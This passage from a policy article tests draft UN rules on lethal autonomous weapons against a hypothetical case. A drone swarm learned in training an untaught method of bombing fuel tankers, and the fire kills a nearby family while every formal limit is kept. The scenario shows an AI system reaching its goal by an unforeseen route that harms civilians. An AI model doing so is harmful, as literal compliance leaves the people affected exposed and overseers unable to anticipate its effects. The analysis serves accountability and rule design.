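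Some observers and former officers want a separate process without the consensus rule. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions used such a process, and their treaties entered into force without the United States, Russia or China. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard and discourage some buyers. It would not bind the countries with the largest swarm programmes, and its members might leave if they felt threatened. In 2025 five countries bordering Russia announced they were leaving the landmine treaty.

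### Testing the draft rules on one swarm

Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy military trucks in an area three kilometres across. The drones have 30 minutes and may make at most twenty attacks. Her staff have checked that the bombs endanger nobody more than 30 metres away and that trucks rarely park that close to houses.

In training, the swarm learned to attack a convoy's fuel tanker first, which no instructor had taught it. The fire destroys the trucks beside the tanker, so the swarm needs fewer bombs. On this mission, the tanker is 80 metres uphill from some houses, and burning fuel runs down the road and kills a family. Every drone has stayed inside the area, kept to the time limit and attacked a permitted target.

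The table applies the draft rules in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 version. The group changed parts of the text before it adopted its report in September 2026.

| Draft rule | Does the attack comply? |
|---|---|
| No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | Unclear |
| Limits on target types, area, duration and number of attacks | Yes |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system itself | Probably |
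| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | Yes, but this does not put out the fire |
| Use only within a perimeter and against military objects | Yes |
| Legal review of modifications that significantly affect targeting or expected effects | Probably, since nobody modified the swarm |

The ban is unclear because it does not specify who must be able to anticipate the effects. The commander expected twenty small explosions, but an engineer who had watched the training recordings could have expected a fire. Another provision refers to "those responsible for their use", which points to the commander and her superiors. However, that provision only sets out what states "should" ensure, whereas the ban is absolute.

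The swarm changed neither its area nor its list of targets, and it learned the tanker method before anyone approved it. If it had learned the method during the mission, the attack would look more like a breach of the rule on mission parameters, because the draft specifically mentions real-time machine learning. This is an odd result, since the family would have died either way. But the distinction has some value, because officials can study a method before launch only if the swarm already has it.

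Limits on the number of attacks work badly here too, because one attack did most of the damage. A limit on total damage would work better, but a drone cannot easily calculate where burning fuel will run.

Other rules would treat the case differently. The ICRC's proposal to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians would have ruled out the mission if the houses were occupied. Under Ukraine's ban, a person would have had to approve the tanker as a target, and might have noticed the houses if the image showed enough of the surrounding area. China's definition would not cover the swarm if someone could stop it. Directive 3000.09 would allow the mission if reviewers thought that choosing the area and target type was an appropriate level of judgement.

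Banning every unfamiliar method would also prevent the same attack in an empty desert, where destroying a convoy with one bomb might save lives. A better rule would require reviewers to ask, before the swarm is approved, what each of its strangest successful methods would do near houses. If the developer's recordings showed burning tankers and nobody studied them, the developer and the approving official are more to blame than the commander. If the method never appeared in honest and thorough testing, perhaps nobody is to blame.

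That excuse covers only the first fire. Any commander who learns of it has to expect another, and would be reckless to use the swarm near houses without a new limit. But she may not learn of it if it broke no law. The draft would require states to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law of war. If the swarm had lawfully burned a tanker in an open field the week before, the unit might have reported it simply as a success.
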